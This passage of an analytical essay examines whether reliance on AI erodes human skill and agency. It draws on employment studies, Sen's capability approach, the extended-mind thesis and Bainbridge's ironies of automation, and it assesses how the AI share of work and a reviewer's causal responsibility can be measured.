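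All four models assume that people become experts mainly by doing junior work or by working alongside experts. The trials in which students learned from AI tutors suggest that people could learn some of this in other ways, and pilots already do part of their training in simulators. But much of what a junior lawyer picks up, such as how to tell when a client is hiding something, is hard to teach in a course. How much automation damages training depends largely on how much of each profession's knowledge is similarly hard to teach.

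### Are firms hiring fewer juniors?

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used American payroll records and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to less exposed occupations, while employment of experienced workers held steady. The declines were concentrated in occupations where AI automates work rather than assists with it.

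An update in August 2026 put the gap at 19%, according to The Indian Express' *Entry-level employment falls 19% in most AI-exposed jobs, Stanford study finds*. Young people's employment in the more exposed jobs actually fell by about 11%, not the 19% in the headline. Nearly half of the gap comes from 10% growth in the other jobs. The researchers traced the gap to lower hiring.

Other studies have found similar results. Hosseini and Lichtinger, whom Ide cites, found that firms adopting generative AI cut junior employment by 9% relative to other firms but did not cut senior employment. Financial Express' *A brutal 11% plunge* describes a study by Hyunjin Kim and Rembrand Koning in which entry-level staff made up 19% of the workforce at startups built around AI and 30% at other startups. Adjusting for industry and age narrowed the gap to about four percentage points. Kim and Koning add that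 if AI makes it easier to start companies, new firms could make up for the missing jobs.

The contrary evidence is mixed. Ide cites an American study by Johnston and Makridis that found gains in jobs and pay for younger workers, though Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that the study's data may be too coarse. In Brazil, AI seems to have displaced young people in administrative jobs but helped those in production. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found that chatbots spread widely and changed people's tasks but had little measurable effect on earnings.

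Young people may also be struggling for reasons unrelated to automation. Higher Ed Dive's *The economy is shutting young adults out of career-entry jobs, analysis finds* reports that American employers are keeping their staff and hiring few new people of any kind. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis attribute about a third of the rise in unemployment among 18- to 24-year-olds to growing demand for AI skills, which is different from AI doing juniors' work. Researchers at the New York Fed point to remote work, which makes beginners harder to train. Remote work can't fully explain the payroll results, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues found much the same pattern when they left out jobs that people can do remotely.

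Even if AI is the main cause, fewer junior jobs would not prove that fewer people are becoming experts. Ide points out that nobody has systematically tracked where the affected juniors go. Some may learn the same trade at a smaller firm. A shortage of senior professionals would also take years to appear, since a 23-year-old who wasn't hired in 2025 might not have become a senior lawyer until well into the 2030s.

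Industrial robots have been in use long enough to provide a partial test. Asriyan and colleagues found, as their theory predicts, that in American industries where robots mainly took over junior tasks, employment fell more, the workforce was older and pay rose more steeply with age. But an industry that stops hiring for any reason will have an ageing workforce, and none of these findings measures how skilled the remaining workers were.

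## Is unaided skill the right test of capability?

Most of the evidence on skill loss comes from testing people after taking their tools away. This can seem an odd test of capability, since short-sighted drivers are tested with their glasses on and few employers care how well an accountant adds up without a spreadsheet. If AI remains available, people could lose unaided capability and still be able to do everything they want.

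### Capability with the tools included

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen developed the "capability approach", which takes a person's tools and surroundings into account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) explains that a capability, in this sense, is a real opportunity to do or be something, such as to travel or to be well nourished. Someone who has the legal right to vote but lives 200 kilometres from the polling station, with no car or bus, does not have a real opportunity to vote. We would also learn very little about the life a wheelchair user can lead by measuring how far she can get without the chair.

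For Sen, though, capability depends on more than what a person owns. Two people with the same resources may be able to do very different things with them, depending on what the literature calls "conversion factors", such as personal abilities and social and physical conditions. The two analysts who wrote about Lisbon had the same AI system. Analyst A got sound advice out of it because he could tell the rent figures were out of date. Skill therefore still matters in Sen's approach, because it helps determine what a person can get from a tool.

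The philosopher Martha Nussbaum distinguishes internal capabilities, which are a person's own developed abilities, from combined capabilities, which also require suitable external circumstances (Robeyns 2014, *Unpacking functionings and capabilities*). A gifted political speaker in a country that jails critics has the internal capability to speak out but not the combined one. AI can produce nearly the opposite case, in which someone with hardly any legal training writes a competent contract. That person still needs the internal capability to ask for the right thing and judge the answer.

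*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1.5 million conversations with an AI assistant, treats deskilling as disempowering only when the lost skill is integral to perceiving the world accurately, making value judgements that are truly one's own, or acting on one's values. By this standard, someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but now has GPS has lost a skill without becoming less empowered, an example the paper itself gives.

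The example is persuasive because GPS is more accurate than a sextant, but it assumes that the GPS works. If someone jams or falsifies the signal, a navigator may be wrong about where the ship is, and accurate perception then depends on being able to navigate by the stars. Sharma and colleagues define disempowerment by what happens to a person in a given situation, so a weakness doesn't count as disempowerment until something exposes it.

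### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, go further and argue that a tool can be part of a person's mind. They begin with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Turning a shape on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to select the button, while turning it mentally takes about 1,000. Players often turn shapes on the screen just to see whether they fit. Clark and Chalmers argue that a process that would count as thinking if it happened inside the head should also count when part of it happens outside.

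Clark and Chalmers's best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and carries a notebook everywhere to write down what he learns. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga remembers the address and walks there too. Most people would agree that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled the address. Clark and Chalmers think Otto believed it too, before he opened the notebook. If they are right, testing Otto without his notebook is like testing Inga with part of her brain removed.

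One objection is that real mental abilities go wherever the person goes, whereas a notebook can get lost. Clark and Chalmers accept that the abilities people always carry are interesting in their own right, but they think what matters is whether a resource is reliably there when needed, not where it is. Otto can't read his notebook in the shower, but Inga's memory is also unavailable at times, such as when she is asleep or very drunk.

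People who think with a tool may also keep the skill it replaces. Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, mainly ask whether a language model could itself have an extended mind, but they also consider a version of Inga who uses a notebook even though she remembers the address. They see no good reason to treat her notebook differently from Otto's. Similarly, someone who multiplies 777 by 999 on paper is thinking with the paper even if she could have done it in her head. So someone can believe in the extended mind and still, without contradiction, want people to keep their unaided skills as a backup.

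### Does AI meet the conditions?

Clark and Chalmers identify four features that make Otto's case so clear. A chatbot has some of them.

| Feature | Otto's notebook | A chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| The person rarely acts on relevant matters without consulting it | Yes | True of some heavy users |
| The information is easy to get | Yes | Usually |
| The person accepts the information automatically | Yes | Some users do, often unwisely |
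| The person consciously accepted the information at some earlier time | Yes | No, if the answer is new |

In 1998, Clark and Chalmers expected the internet to fail several of their criteria for being part of a person's mind, unless the person was unusually reliant on computers, good at using them and trusting. Many people now rely on computers, use them well and trust them to that degree.

The last two rows are the problem. Clark and Chalmers say it is arguable whether belief requires the fourth feature, but that feature explains why Otto's trust is reasonable. He accepted every entry before he wrote it down, so he doesn't need to check it again. A chatbot user, however, is often seeing the answer for the first time. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) gives the usual reason for checking such answers, which is that even fluent and logical ones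 can contain omissions, fabrications and overconfident claims.

Margondai and colleagues therefore conclude that someone who uses a language model well is consulting it rather than extending their mind with it. By this standard, Analyst B, who adopted the AI's conclusion without examining it, comes closer to having an extended mind than Analyst A, who checked everything. So having an extended mind in this sense doesn't indicate that a person is using the tool well.

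The same difficulty affects moral advice. *AI as IA* (2025) considers an argument about Theodore, an imaginary man who relies on an AI adviser for ethical decisions: if the adviser is part of his mind, its moral reasoning is authentically his. But under the conditions that Clark restated in 2010, the adviser becomes part of his mind only if he more or less automatically accepts what it tells him, which is what worries people about relying on such an adviser.

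AI could still meet the conditions for some uses. Someone who has checked hundreds of an AI's unit conversions without finding a mistake can reasonably stop checking them, as people do with calculators, while still checking its legal advice. Clark's position on generative AI is also compatible with selective trust. According to *Doom Researching* (2026), he argued in 2025 that AI systems can in principle become part of a person's thinking, but that people need "extended cognitive hygiene", meaning habits that keep delegated thinking from degrading their own.

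Margondai and colleagues prefer Hernández-Orallo and Vold's idea of "AI extenders", which doesn't require automatic acceptance. On this account, what the person can do with the AI and what they can do alone matter more than whether the AI is strictly part of the mind.

### Checking a machine that is better than you

People who have to check AI output need the skills to do so. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why this is difficult, mostly with examples from industrial plants. Designers may automate a plant because they consider its operators unreliable, but they still leave the operators the tasks that the designers can't work out how to automate. Those tasks are usually watching the system and taking over when something goes wrong.

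Watching an automated process doesn't maintain the skills needed to take it over. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new setting with few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots back and forth. After years of watching, the experienced operator may have become a beginner again. She will also have forgotten what she rarely used of her knowledge of the plant, and she won't have an up-to-date picture of the process. Bainbridge notes that operators who controlled a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for it. An operator who takes over in an emergency has no time for that, even though a plant in trouble demands more skill than usual.

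People are also bad at keeping watch. Even a highly motivated person can't pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Automatic alarms help, but then someone has to notice when an alarm stops working. Having operators write down the readings doesn't solve the problem, since people can copy numbers without taking them in.

Bainbridge regarded another irony as more serious. A company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check its decisions. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The operator can't follow the calculations at the computer's speed, so at best she can judge whether the results look acceptable. If the company automated the decision because human judgement wasn't good enough, her judgement is a poor basis for overruling the computer.

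That is too pessimistic for much of what people do with AI. Bainbridge's operators had to keep up with a running process, but an analyst can spend two days on a report. Some answers are also far easier to check than to find. It takes a while to find that 9,991 is 97 × 103, but anyone who can multiply can confirm it. People can also check AI output with a search engine or a second AI system.

These methods work less well when nobody can say exactly what a right answer would look like. Two AI systems may make the same mistake, and both may fail to flag that a report on Lisbon omits the one consideration that matters. To catch the omission, the firm may need someone who could have written the report.

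Such people may become scarce. Bainbridge observed that former manual operators were running the automated plants of her day, and warned that later generations couldn't be expected to have the same skills. Classroom theory would not be enough, because people learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing the results. She suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, failing that, practise on a simulator. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they almost never have to step in. Almost thirty years later, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues reviewed three fields that depend heavily on technology to see where Bainbridge's ironies persisted (*The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, 2012).

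### An average of 88

Suppose a person scores 60 on a task without help. With an AI tool they score 90, but after a few years of using it they would score only 50 alone. The tool is available 95% of the time.

Average score = 0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × 50 = 85.5 + 2.5 = 88

The person is 28 points better off on average. Their average would fall below its old level only if the tool were available less than 25% of the time, since 0.25 × 90 + 0.75 × 50 = 60. Anyone who cared only about the average would see little reason to preserve unaided skill.

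| Person | Score with the tool | Score without it | Average at 95% availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never uses the tool | – | 60 | 60 |
| Uses it and keeps the old skill | 90 | 60 | 88.5 |
| Uses it and loses some skill | 90 | 50 | 88 |
| Uses it and never learned the skill | 90 | 10 | 86 |

The person who can do almost nothing alone averages only 2.5 points less than the one who kept all their skill. That result depends on the assumption behind the column of 90s, that unaided skill makes no difference while the tool is working.

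A decline in skill may make a large difference if the person has to catch the tool's mistakes. Suppose the tool makes a serious error in 10 tasks out of 100, and any error the person misses reduces that task's score to zero. At first the person catches eight of the ten errors, and their score of 90 with the tool already reflects the two they miss. If their skill declines and they catch only four, the six missed errors lower their score with the tool to about 86 and their overall average from 88 to about 84.5.

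In this example, a person who has lost the skill loses half a point to outages and about 3.5 points to missed errors. The numbers are invented, but they show how losing a skill can do more damage while the tool is running than while it is down. The person might not notice, and neither would a manager who relied on the same tool to assess the work.

The average also doesn't show how many people lose the tool at the same time. In a firm with 100 such workers, if the tool fails for different people on different days, about five are without it on a typical day, and the other 95 can cover for them. If it fails for everyone at once, the average over the year is the same, but the whole firm scores 50 on one day in twenty. A hospital in that position couldn't borrow skilled staff from a neighboring hospital that used the same supplier.

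Failures can also come at the worst time. A flood that cuts off a hospital's network may also fill its emergency department. Whether a score of 50 is good enough depends on the task. If the lowest safe score is 55, a person who was always safe before is now unsafe 5% of the time, even though their average score is much higher.

### Dependence on the supplier

A tool can fail, but its supplier can also withdraw it. When the person in the example started using the tool, losing it would have lowered their score by 30 points, from 90 to 60. Now it would lower their score by 40. If each point is worth the same to them, a supplier with no competitors could charge up to a third more for a tool that hasn't improved. Competition would limit this, as long as people could easily switch.

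Treating the tool as part of the mind makes dependence on a supplier more troubling. Otto owns his notebook, and nobody can revise it overnight, as a supplier can revise an AI system. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with a person's environment may sometimes be as morally serious as interfering with the person. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues similarly that if an AI system is part of how someone thinks, anyone who restricts it also restricts the conditions of that person's thinking, and so needs a justification proportionate to the disruption. The paper holds that this applies even if the AI only supports the person's thinking without being part of it.

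In *Rethinking Human-AI interactions through the maintainability*, Oliveira (2025) proposes adding maintainability to the conditions under which the extended-mind thesis counts a tool as part of a person's mind. Otto can recopy a torn page of his notebook himself, but someone who thinks with a hosted AI model has to rely on the company that runs the model to maintain it.

### Which skills should stay unaided?

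For most everyday purposes, combined capability is the better measure of what a person can do. Testing people without their tools would badly underrate Otto and treat forgetting long division as a harm in itself. But people should keep an unaided skill if nobody could otherwise notice the tool's serious errors, prevent serious harm while the tool is unavailable, or judge whether the result is what they want.

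| Skill | What happens if the tool is wrong or missing | Who should keep the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Long division | Another calculator is usually within reach | Most people need only enough arithmetic to spot an absurd answer |
| Fixing a ship's position without GPS | The ship may run aground before the signal returns | Someone on every ship that sails out of sight of land |
| Flying without the flight computer | The crew can't stop and wait | Every airline crew |
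| Drafting a report quickly | The report is late | Nobody, unless lateness does serious harm |
| Judging the evidence in a report | A bad decision may go unnoticed for years | Whoever approves the report |
| Knowing what one wants from the result | Someone else's priorities may decide the matter | Everyone |

A person can meet the criterion with a backup other than their own unaided skill. Otto can't recover his memory by practising, but a copy of the notebook or a friend who knows the address would protect him if he lost the original. A firm could rely on a few people who can work without the AI, provided they are available when it fails and don't depend on the same supplier.

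Drafting and judging are harder to separate than the table's rows suggest. If Bainbridge is right that people acquire this kind of knowledge only by using it, an analyst who never drafts a report may eventually be unable to judge one. The firm would then have to have analysts draft some reports themselves to maintain their ability to judge. How much drafting they would need is an empirical question, and the answer probably varies between professions.

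People don't necessarily need to keep all the unaided skill they had before they started using the tool. Sen used "basic capabilities" to set a cut-off for poverty, not to rank everyone's standard of living, and unaided skill could have a similar minimum. If the lowest safe score during an outage is 55, the person in the example has to regain five of the ten points they lost. They may need a higher score to catch the tool's mistakes.

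## How is the share of work done by AI measured, and what does it miss?

A firm can't easily test whether its analysts still have good judgement, but it can easily count how much of each report an AI wrote. AI companies, pollsters and academics now publish many such counts. They don't measure control, because someone who does 20% of the work isn't necessarily 20% in charge.

### Levels of automation

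*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), by Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, uses a ten-level scale to describe how people and machines share work. At level 1, the computer offers no help. At level 4, it suggests one course of action. At level 5, it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6, it gives the person a limited time to object before it acts. At level 10, it decides everything and ignores the person.

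"A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation" (2000) argues that a single level of automation can't describe a whole system, because a task has four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do and doing it. A satnav handles the first two stages almost entirely and suggests a route, but leaves the driving to the driver.

A designer can work out these levels before anyone has used the system. This helps when comparing autopilots, but the levels don't measure what people do with the choices they have. Someone who studies every suggestion and someone who approves every suggestion unread can both be using level 5 automation. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* has a similar limitation, though it names its five levels after the user's role (operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer).

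### Automation and augmentation

Anthropic measures how people use its AI model, Claude. For its Economic Index, an automated system sorts samples of conversations into five patterns, which Anthropic (2026) groups under two labels.

| Pattern | What the user does | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Hands over a whole task, such as translating a document | Automation |
| Feedback loop | Hands over a task, then asks for changes to the result | Automation |
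| Task iteration | Works through the task together with Claude | Augmentation |
| Validation | Asks Claude to check the user's own work | Augmentation |
| Learning | Asks for explanations | Augmentation |

On Claude.ai, the company's chat service, neither label has been far ahead. Fan cites an early split of 57% augmentation to 43% automation. According to Anthropic's January 2026 report, automation then took a narrow lead, but by November 2025 augmentation was ahead again, 52% to 45%. The marketing news site PPC Land puts augmentation at 53% in February 2026.

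These figures leave out much of the most automated work. Programmers have been moving from the Claude.ai chat service to tools such as Claude Code, an agent that edits files and runs code by itself. The split on Claude.ai could therefore hold steady while overall use of Claude became more automated. Anthropic's June 2026 report compares the products by rating how much Claude decides for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher on average than other conversations, and about two-thirds of the gap arose because people delegated more of the work on the same kinds of task. A typical chat that produced a blog post or article went through 13 rounds of discussion, while the typical Claude Code session that did so contained a single instruction.

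Even with complete data, the two labels would be a poor guide to agency. If a novelist sends back a translation of her own book twelve times, until every joke works, the Index classifies the exchange as a feedback loop, which is a form of automation. It counts an exchange as learning, and therefore augmentation, when someone asks Claude to explain two pension plans and then picks whichever one sounds better in the explanation.

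### Code, hours and delegated tasks

Software companies often report how much of their code AI writes. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company was adding to its codebase as of May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The figure covers lines of production code that Anthropic can trace to Claude. Anthropic's leaders have also given an estimate of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.

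A rising share doesn't have to mean that people write less. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote exactly 80% of that, the rest would still exceed everything an engineer wrote in 2024:

8 × (1 − 0.80) = 1.6 times the 2024 amount

People probably wrote less than the remaining 20%, because it includes code that other software generated and some of Claude's code that Anthropic failed to trace. One employee had written no code for about five months. But the 80% figure alone doesn't show whether a company's engineers have stopped programming or still program as much as ever and have added a great deal of AI-written code. Anthropic also cautions that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

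The AI's share of work at the same company can also be measured in hours. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026, AI agents that staff were using interactively ran for six hours for every hour an employee worked. That makes the AI's share of hours 6/7, or about 86%. But one person can run several agents at once, and an hour of an agent's running time may not contain as much work as an hour of a person's.

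Most workplaces keep no such records, so researchers have to ask people. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports a July 2026 survey of 1,106 employed Americans by a research group and the polling firm Ipsos. One in five said that AI now does all or nearly all of some task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor. This figure mainly measures work that other people have lost. For example, a manager who used to give data analysis to a junior colleague and now gives it to an AI delegates as much as before.

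AI seldom did most of the work on respondents' own tasks. Even among people who design software, the heaviest users, only 10% said it did all or nearly all of that work. Respondents used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits. That could be because the outputs were good or because people hadn't looked at them closely, and we can't tell which from the survey.

### The Human Agency Scale

Researchers at Stanford University designed the Human Agency Scale to describe a task by how much human involvement it needs.

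| Level | Definition |
|---|---|
| H1 | The AI handles the task entirely on its own |
| H2 | The AI needs minimal human input to perform at its best |
| H3 | Human and AI are equal partners and do better together than either would alone |
| H4 | The AI needs human input to complete the task successfully |
| H5 | The AI can't function without continuous human involvement |

The researchers associate H1 and H2 with automation and the other three levels with augmentation. They stress that a higher level isn't necessarily better.

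In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) first used the scale to survey 1,500 American workers. Between January and May 2025, the workers rated 844 computer-based tasks from 104 occupations. After a recorded mini-interview about their work, each worker rated only tasks they knew. They rated how much collaboration with the AI "would be needed to complete this task effectively", from none (H1) to essential (H5). Separately, 52 AI experts judged which level was feasible with the technology of the time.

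Workers most often chose equal partnership, the leading answer in 47 of the 104 occupations. Stanford SALT Lab's project website, *Future of Work with AI Agents*, reports that workers chose a higher level of human agency than experts thought necessary on 47.5% of the tasks, and that the gap was two levels on 16.4%. The researchers conclude that workers want more agency than the technology requires.

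That may be true, but the question doesn't establish it. The question was how much collaboration a task needs, and a worker could answer "a lot" simply because they expect the AI to make mistakes. Among workers who voiced concerns about AI, the most common concern was that it wasn't accurate, capable or reliable enough. The experts didn't agree closely with one another either, with agreement of 0.51 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their ratings are also out of date, because AI agents can do much more now than they could in early 2025.

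### 250,000 conversations

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied the same scale to 249,834 Claude.ai conversations from April and May 2026. Anthropic supplied the data and ran the classification, and the Stanford researchers designed the questions and analysed the results. Of the 244,959 conversations the AI classifier could rate, 72% were at H4, which the researchers call "human leads, AI assists". Another 18.2% were at H1 or H2, where the AI does most or all of the task.

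The type of task made a large difference.

| Task | Share of conversations at H1 or H2 |
|---|---|
| Creating presentation slides | 58.7% |
| Converting document formats | 53.3% |
| Creating spreadsheets | 42.9% |
| Personal medical guidance | 4.9% |
| Fixing consumer hardware | 4.2% |

The low figures for medical guidance and hardware repair, which the researchers read as evidence of strong human control, may instead reflect the instructions given to the classifier. These define "human leads" with the wording of H4, that the AI "requires human input to successfully complete the task". Someone who asks about chest pain has to describe it, so the conversation fits H4 even if the person then does whatever the AI recommends. Someone who wants a file converted may have nothing to add after uploading it. That conversation fits H1, although the user knows exactly what the result should be and can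 see at once whether it is right.

The scale therefore measures how much the AI depends on the person. Agency concerns how much the person's goals and judgement shape the result, and this can change separately from the scale rating. For example, if a future model can infer from a user's calendar and inbox what the user now has to tell it, the same task drops from H4 to H2, even though the user's wishes affect the result no less than before.

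Other results from the same conversations are mixed. Users most often asked for the whole output at once instead of breaking the task into steps, which the researchers say suggests "autonomous delegation". But users most often adapted the output substantially, and the share who used it unchanged fell from 21% for trivial tasks to 13% for those with the highest stakes. By contrast, Epoch AI found that workers keep two-thirds of outputs with few or no edits. The difference may be partly because the Stanford classifier counts asking Claude for changes as adapting, whereas Epoch AI asked people how much they had edited the output.

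The classifier's error rate is unknown. To develop each question, the researchers hand-labelled ten conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and compared their labels with an AI model's. The labels matched 56% of the time at first, and the researchers reworded the questions until they matched 100% of the time on those ten conversations. This shows that the final wording suits the conversations used to write it, so a fair test would need new ones. Even a perfect score on ten new conversations wouldn't rule out an error rate of about 26%, because a classifier that is wrong that often would still label all ten correctly about one time in twenty. For privacy reasons, the researchers couldn't check any labels against the Claude.ai conversations themselves.

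The researchers acknowledge that the study also excludes Claude Code and Cowork, the Anthropic agent products in which Claude does the most without supervision. The 72% describes people chatting with an AI in spring 2026, and the figure for all work with AI may well be lower.

### One project, three percentages

Each of these measures needs a unit, and the choice of unit can determine the result. Suppose a small team uses an AI to build a booking system for a clinic.

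| Unit | Done by the AI | Total | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 950 | 1,000 | 95% |
| Subtasks | 12 | 20 | 60% |
| Design decisions | 1 | 10 | 10% |

All three percentages are correct, so a newspaper could accurately report that AI built almost the whole system, and the team could just as accurately say that the team made 90% of the decisions. The average of the three, 55%, doesn't measure any particular aspect of the work.

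The figures can also change even if the work stays the same. If the team's project manager splits each of the AI's 12 subtasks into three, the AI has now completed 36 of 44, and its share rises from 60% to 82%. Something similar happens in the Economic Index, because Claude Code breaks a programming job into many small requests and the Index labels them as separate tasks.

Counting decisions comes closer to measuring agency, but it treats all decisions as equal. A single decision by the AI might set the colour of a button or let every receptionist read every patient's records. The count also gives a person full credit for a decision they approved without thinking, a problem that measures of causal responsibility are meant to address.

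Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. A classifier identified the meaningful decisions in each session and labelled each as made by the person or the AI. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Whether programmers are handing over control therefore depends on which kind of decision is counted.

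The amount of work Claude does is an ambiguous sign of who is in charge. Claude took about 16 actions per instruction in sessions where it made more than 80% of the planning decisions, and about eight in sessions where the user made more than 80% of the execution decisions. More work by the AI can therefore be associated with less human control, but it is also associated with human expertise.

| User's apparent expertise in the task | Actions by Claude per instruction | Words written by Claude per instruction | Sessions with verified success |
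|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | About 5 | About 600 | 15% |
| Expert | About 12 | About 3,200 | About 30% |

An expert can give an instruction precise enough for the AI to do useful work for longer. If Claude's output per instruction rises at a company, the staff may have stopped planning, or they may have become better at planning. The expertise ratings also have weaknesses, since a model based them partly on how precisely people phrased their instructions. Anthropic says the classifiers are hard to validate because many sessions are too long and complex for people to label reliably.

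### Directing without doing, and doing without directing

An architect lays no bricks, so her share of the hours worked on a building site is close to zero. The building still follows her drawings, and if she moves a staircase, dozens of people change what they do. A man who can't move his hands may write a letter to his daughter by looking at letters on a screen while software completes his words and sentences. The software may type most of the characters, but the letter expresses what he wants to tell her as long as he can reject every suggestion that doesn't.

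In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults who had used AI about 45 possible uses, from finding recipes to emotional support. In their written answers, respondents often wanted the AI to carry out much of a task while they kept oversight or the final say. These preferences concerned imagined situations and may not match how much people would check the AI's work on a busy day. Doing the work oneself can also matter for its own sake, as it did for the people in supported living who kept more of their sense of self by doing things by hand.

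A courier for a delivery app does all the cycling, carrying and climbing of stairs, so by any physical measure the software's share of the work is zero. But the software assigns her orders, sets their sequence and her pay, and may determine whether she works next week. Researchers call this algorithmic management.

*From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) documents similar arrangements in other jobs. The researchers interviewed 16 American workers in healthcare, finance and management, and found AI in three roles. For doctors it was an assistant, and the doctors made the final decision. For bankers it was an arbiter that approved or refused loans, and the bankers had to explain the result to customers. For some staff, such as crew members at chain businesses, it was a manager that assigned shifts or tasks.

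The bankers are the hardest case for any measure based on work. They still dealt with the customers, but the software made the decision and they had to answer for the result. Lee and colleagues call this "accountability-authority asymmetry". Sixteen interviews can show that such arrangements exist but not how common they are, and none of the people interviewed was a courier. The software's control isn't always complete, either. Lee and colleagues cite research on warehouse workers who subverted the metrics while appearing to comply with them.

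### What the share is good for

The share of work done by AI is still worth measuring, as long as the unit stays the same from year to year. It helps a company predict its costs and decide how many people to hire. It also matters for workers' bargaining power, because people can only threaten to withhold work that someone needs them to do.

The share of work done by AI can also show where to look for a loss of skill. If AI starts to draft 90% of a firm's reports, the firm knows which skill its analysts have mostly stopped practising and can test it. The firm can't predict the test result from the share alone, because the result also depends on what the analysts do with the time they save.

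The volume of AI output can limit human control. An average instruction in Claude Code produces about 2,400 words, which would take ten minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. People can't be reading all the output if that would take more time than they have, though a small amount of output doesn't prove that anyone checked it. Anthropic's staff have responded by building tools to monitor their agents, and those tools now determine much of what a person sees.

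### What usage logs can't show

Companies that run AI services hold records of millions of conversations, but Fan argues that these records can't show whether AI is making people less capable. They contain the task, the pattern of interaction and the AI's output, but not what the user could do alone before the conversation or a month later.

Conversation logs don't show what people retain afterwards or what they do outside the chat. If two students ask for an explanation of compound interest and get the same reply, their logs are identical, even if one can later work out a loan repayment unaided in an exam and the other has forgotten everything by the weekend. Analyst A checked the rent figures in other sources, but a log of his conversation would show only his request for a complete report, and a classifier would probably label it automation.

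Fan adds that the people in these records are mostly skilled workers using abilities they already have, which makes them the wrong group for studying whether beginners are acquiring those abilities. In Fan's review, the trials that test how beginners perform without AI have at most about a thousand participants, and no study links people's conversations with a general-purpose assistant to later tests of the same people on a large scale.

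Some results from logs describe teaching but don't show whether the user learned anything. Shao and colleagues report that Claude actively taught the user in 67% of the conversations in which the user was trying to learn something. Conversations with active teaching therefore make up about 47% of the full sample. The percentage measures what Claude did, so a conversation counts as teaching even if Claude explains something well and the user ignores it.

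Anthropic's June 2026 report linked about 9,700 users' survey answers to their usage records. About 68% said they learned more with AI, and people who delegated whole tasks said so about as often as everyone else. This is mildly reassuring, but Anthropic notes that these are self-assessments and don't rule out that users are losing skills.

Logs are much more informative when a service already tests its users. Competitive programmers receive a rating after each contest, and Fan describes a study by Yao that compared these ratings with how people practised. Signs of reliance on AI during practice predicted smaller gains in skill among people who used it as a substitute for their own work, but not among those who used it to complement that work. The programmers chose how to use AI, so the study can't establish that substitution caused the smaller gains.

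## How can one tell whether a person really made a decision?

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure a person's "causal responsibility" by how poorly the machine's output alone predicts the person's choices. Someone who approves an AI's recommendations unread scores zero. Their main example is autonomous weapons, where governments promise to keep a human "in the loop", but the same calculation works for loans or medical scans.

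### Predicting the person from the machine

The score uses entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory, which is counted in bits. If p(x) is the probability of each possible choice, then:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) · log₂ p(x)

A choice that is equally likely to be yes or no has an entropy of 1 bit, and a choice that is certain to be yes has an entropy of 0. Let X be the person's choice and Y the machine's output. H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains about the choice once one knows the output, and the responsibility score is the remaining share:

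Resp = H(X|Y) / H(X)

The score is 0 if the output always reveals the choice, and 1 if it reveals nothing.

Suppose a machine recommends approving half of all loan applications and rejecting the other half, and a reviewer departs from it in 2% of cases of each kind. She approves half of the applications overall, so H(X) is 1 bit. Once we know the recommendation, we can predict her choice with 98% confidence:

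H(X|Y) = −(0.98 · log₂ 0.98 + 0.02 · log₂ 0.02) ≈ 0.14

Her score is therefore 0.14. A reviewer who disagrees in 30% of cases scores 0.88 rather than 0.30, because the score measures how unpredictable the reviewer is, not how often they disagree.

One can also calculate the remaining uncertainty as H(X|Y) = H(X,Y) − H(Y), where H(X,Y) is the uncertainty about the choice and the output together. The 2018 paper gives this formula correctly, but Douer and Meyer (2019) misprint it as H(X,Y) − H(X) in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*. The misprint makes no difference in the loan example, where H(X) and H(Y) are both 1 bit, but it matters when the machine favours one answer. If the machine approves 90% of applications and the reviewer decides by tossing a coin, the correct score is 1, but the misprinted formula gives 0.47.

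### Why a coin-tosser gets full marks

A reviewer who decides by tossing a coin gets the highest possible score, although she has judged nothing, while a careful reviewer can get a very low score. Suppose the careful reviewer never looks at the machine's recommendations, and she and the machine each judge 99% of applications correctly, using different evidence. They will disagree on about 2% of applications, so she scores 0.14. A reviewer who copies the machine's recommendations but clicks the wrong button 2% of the time gets the same score.

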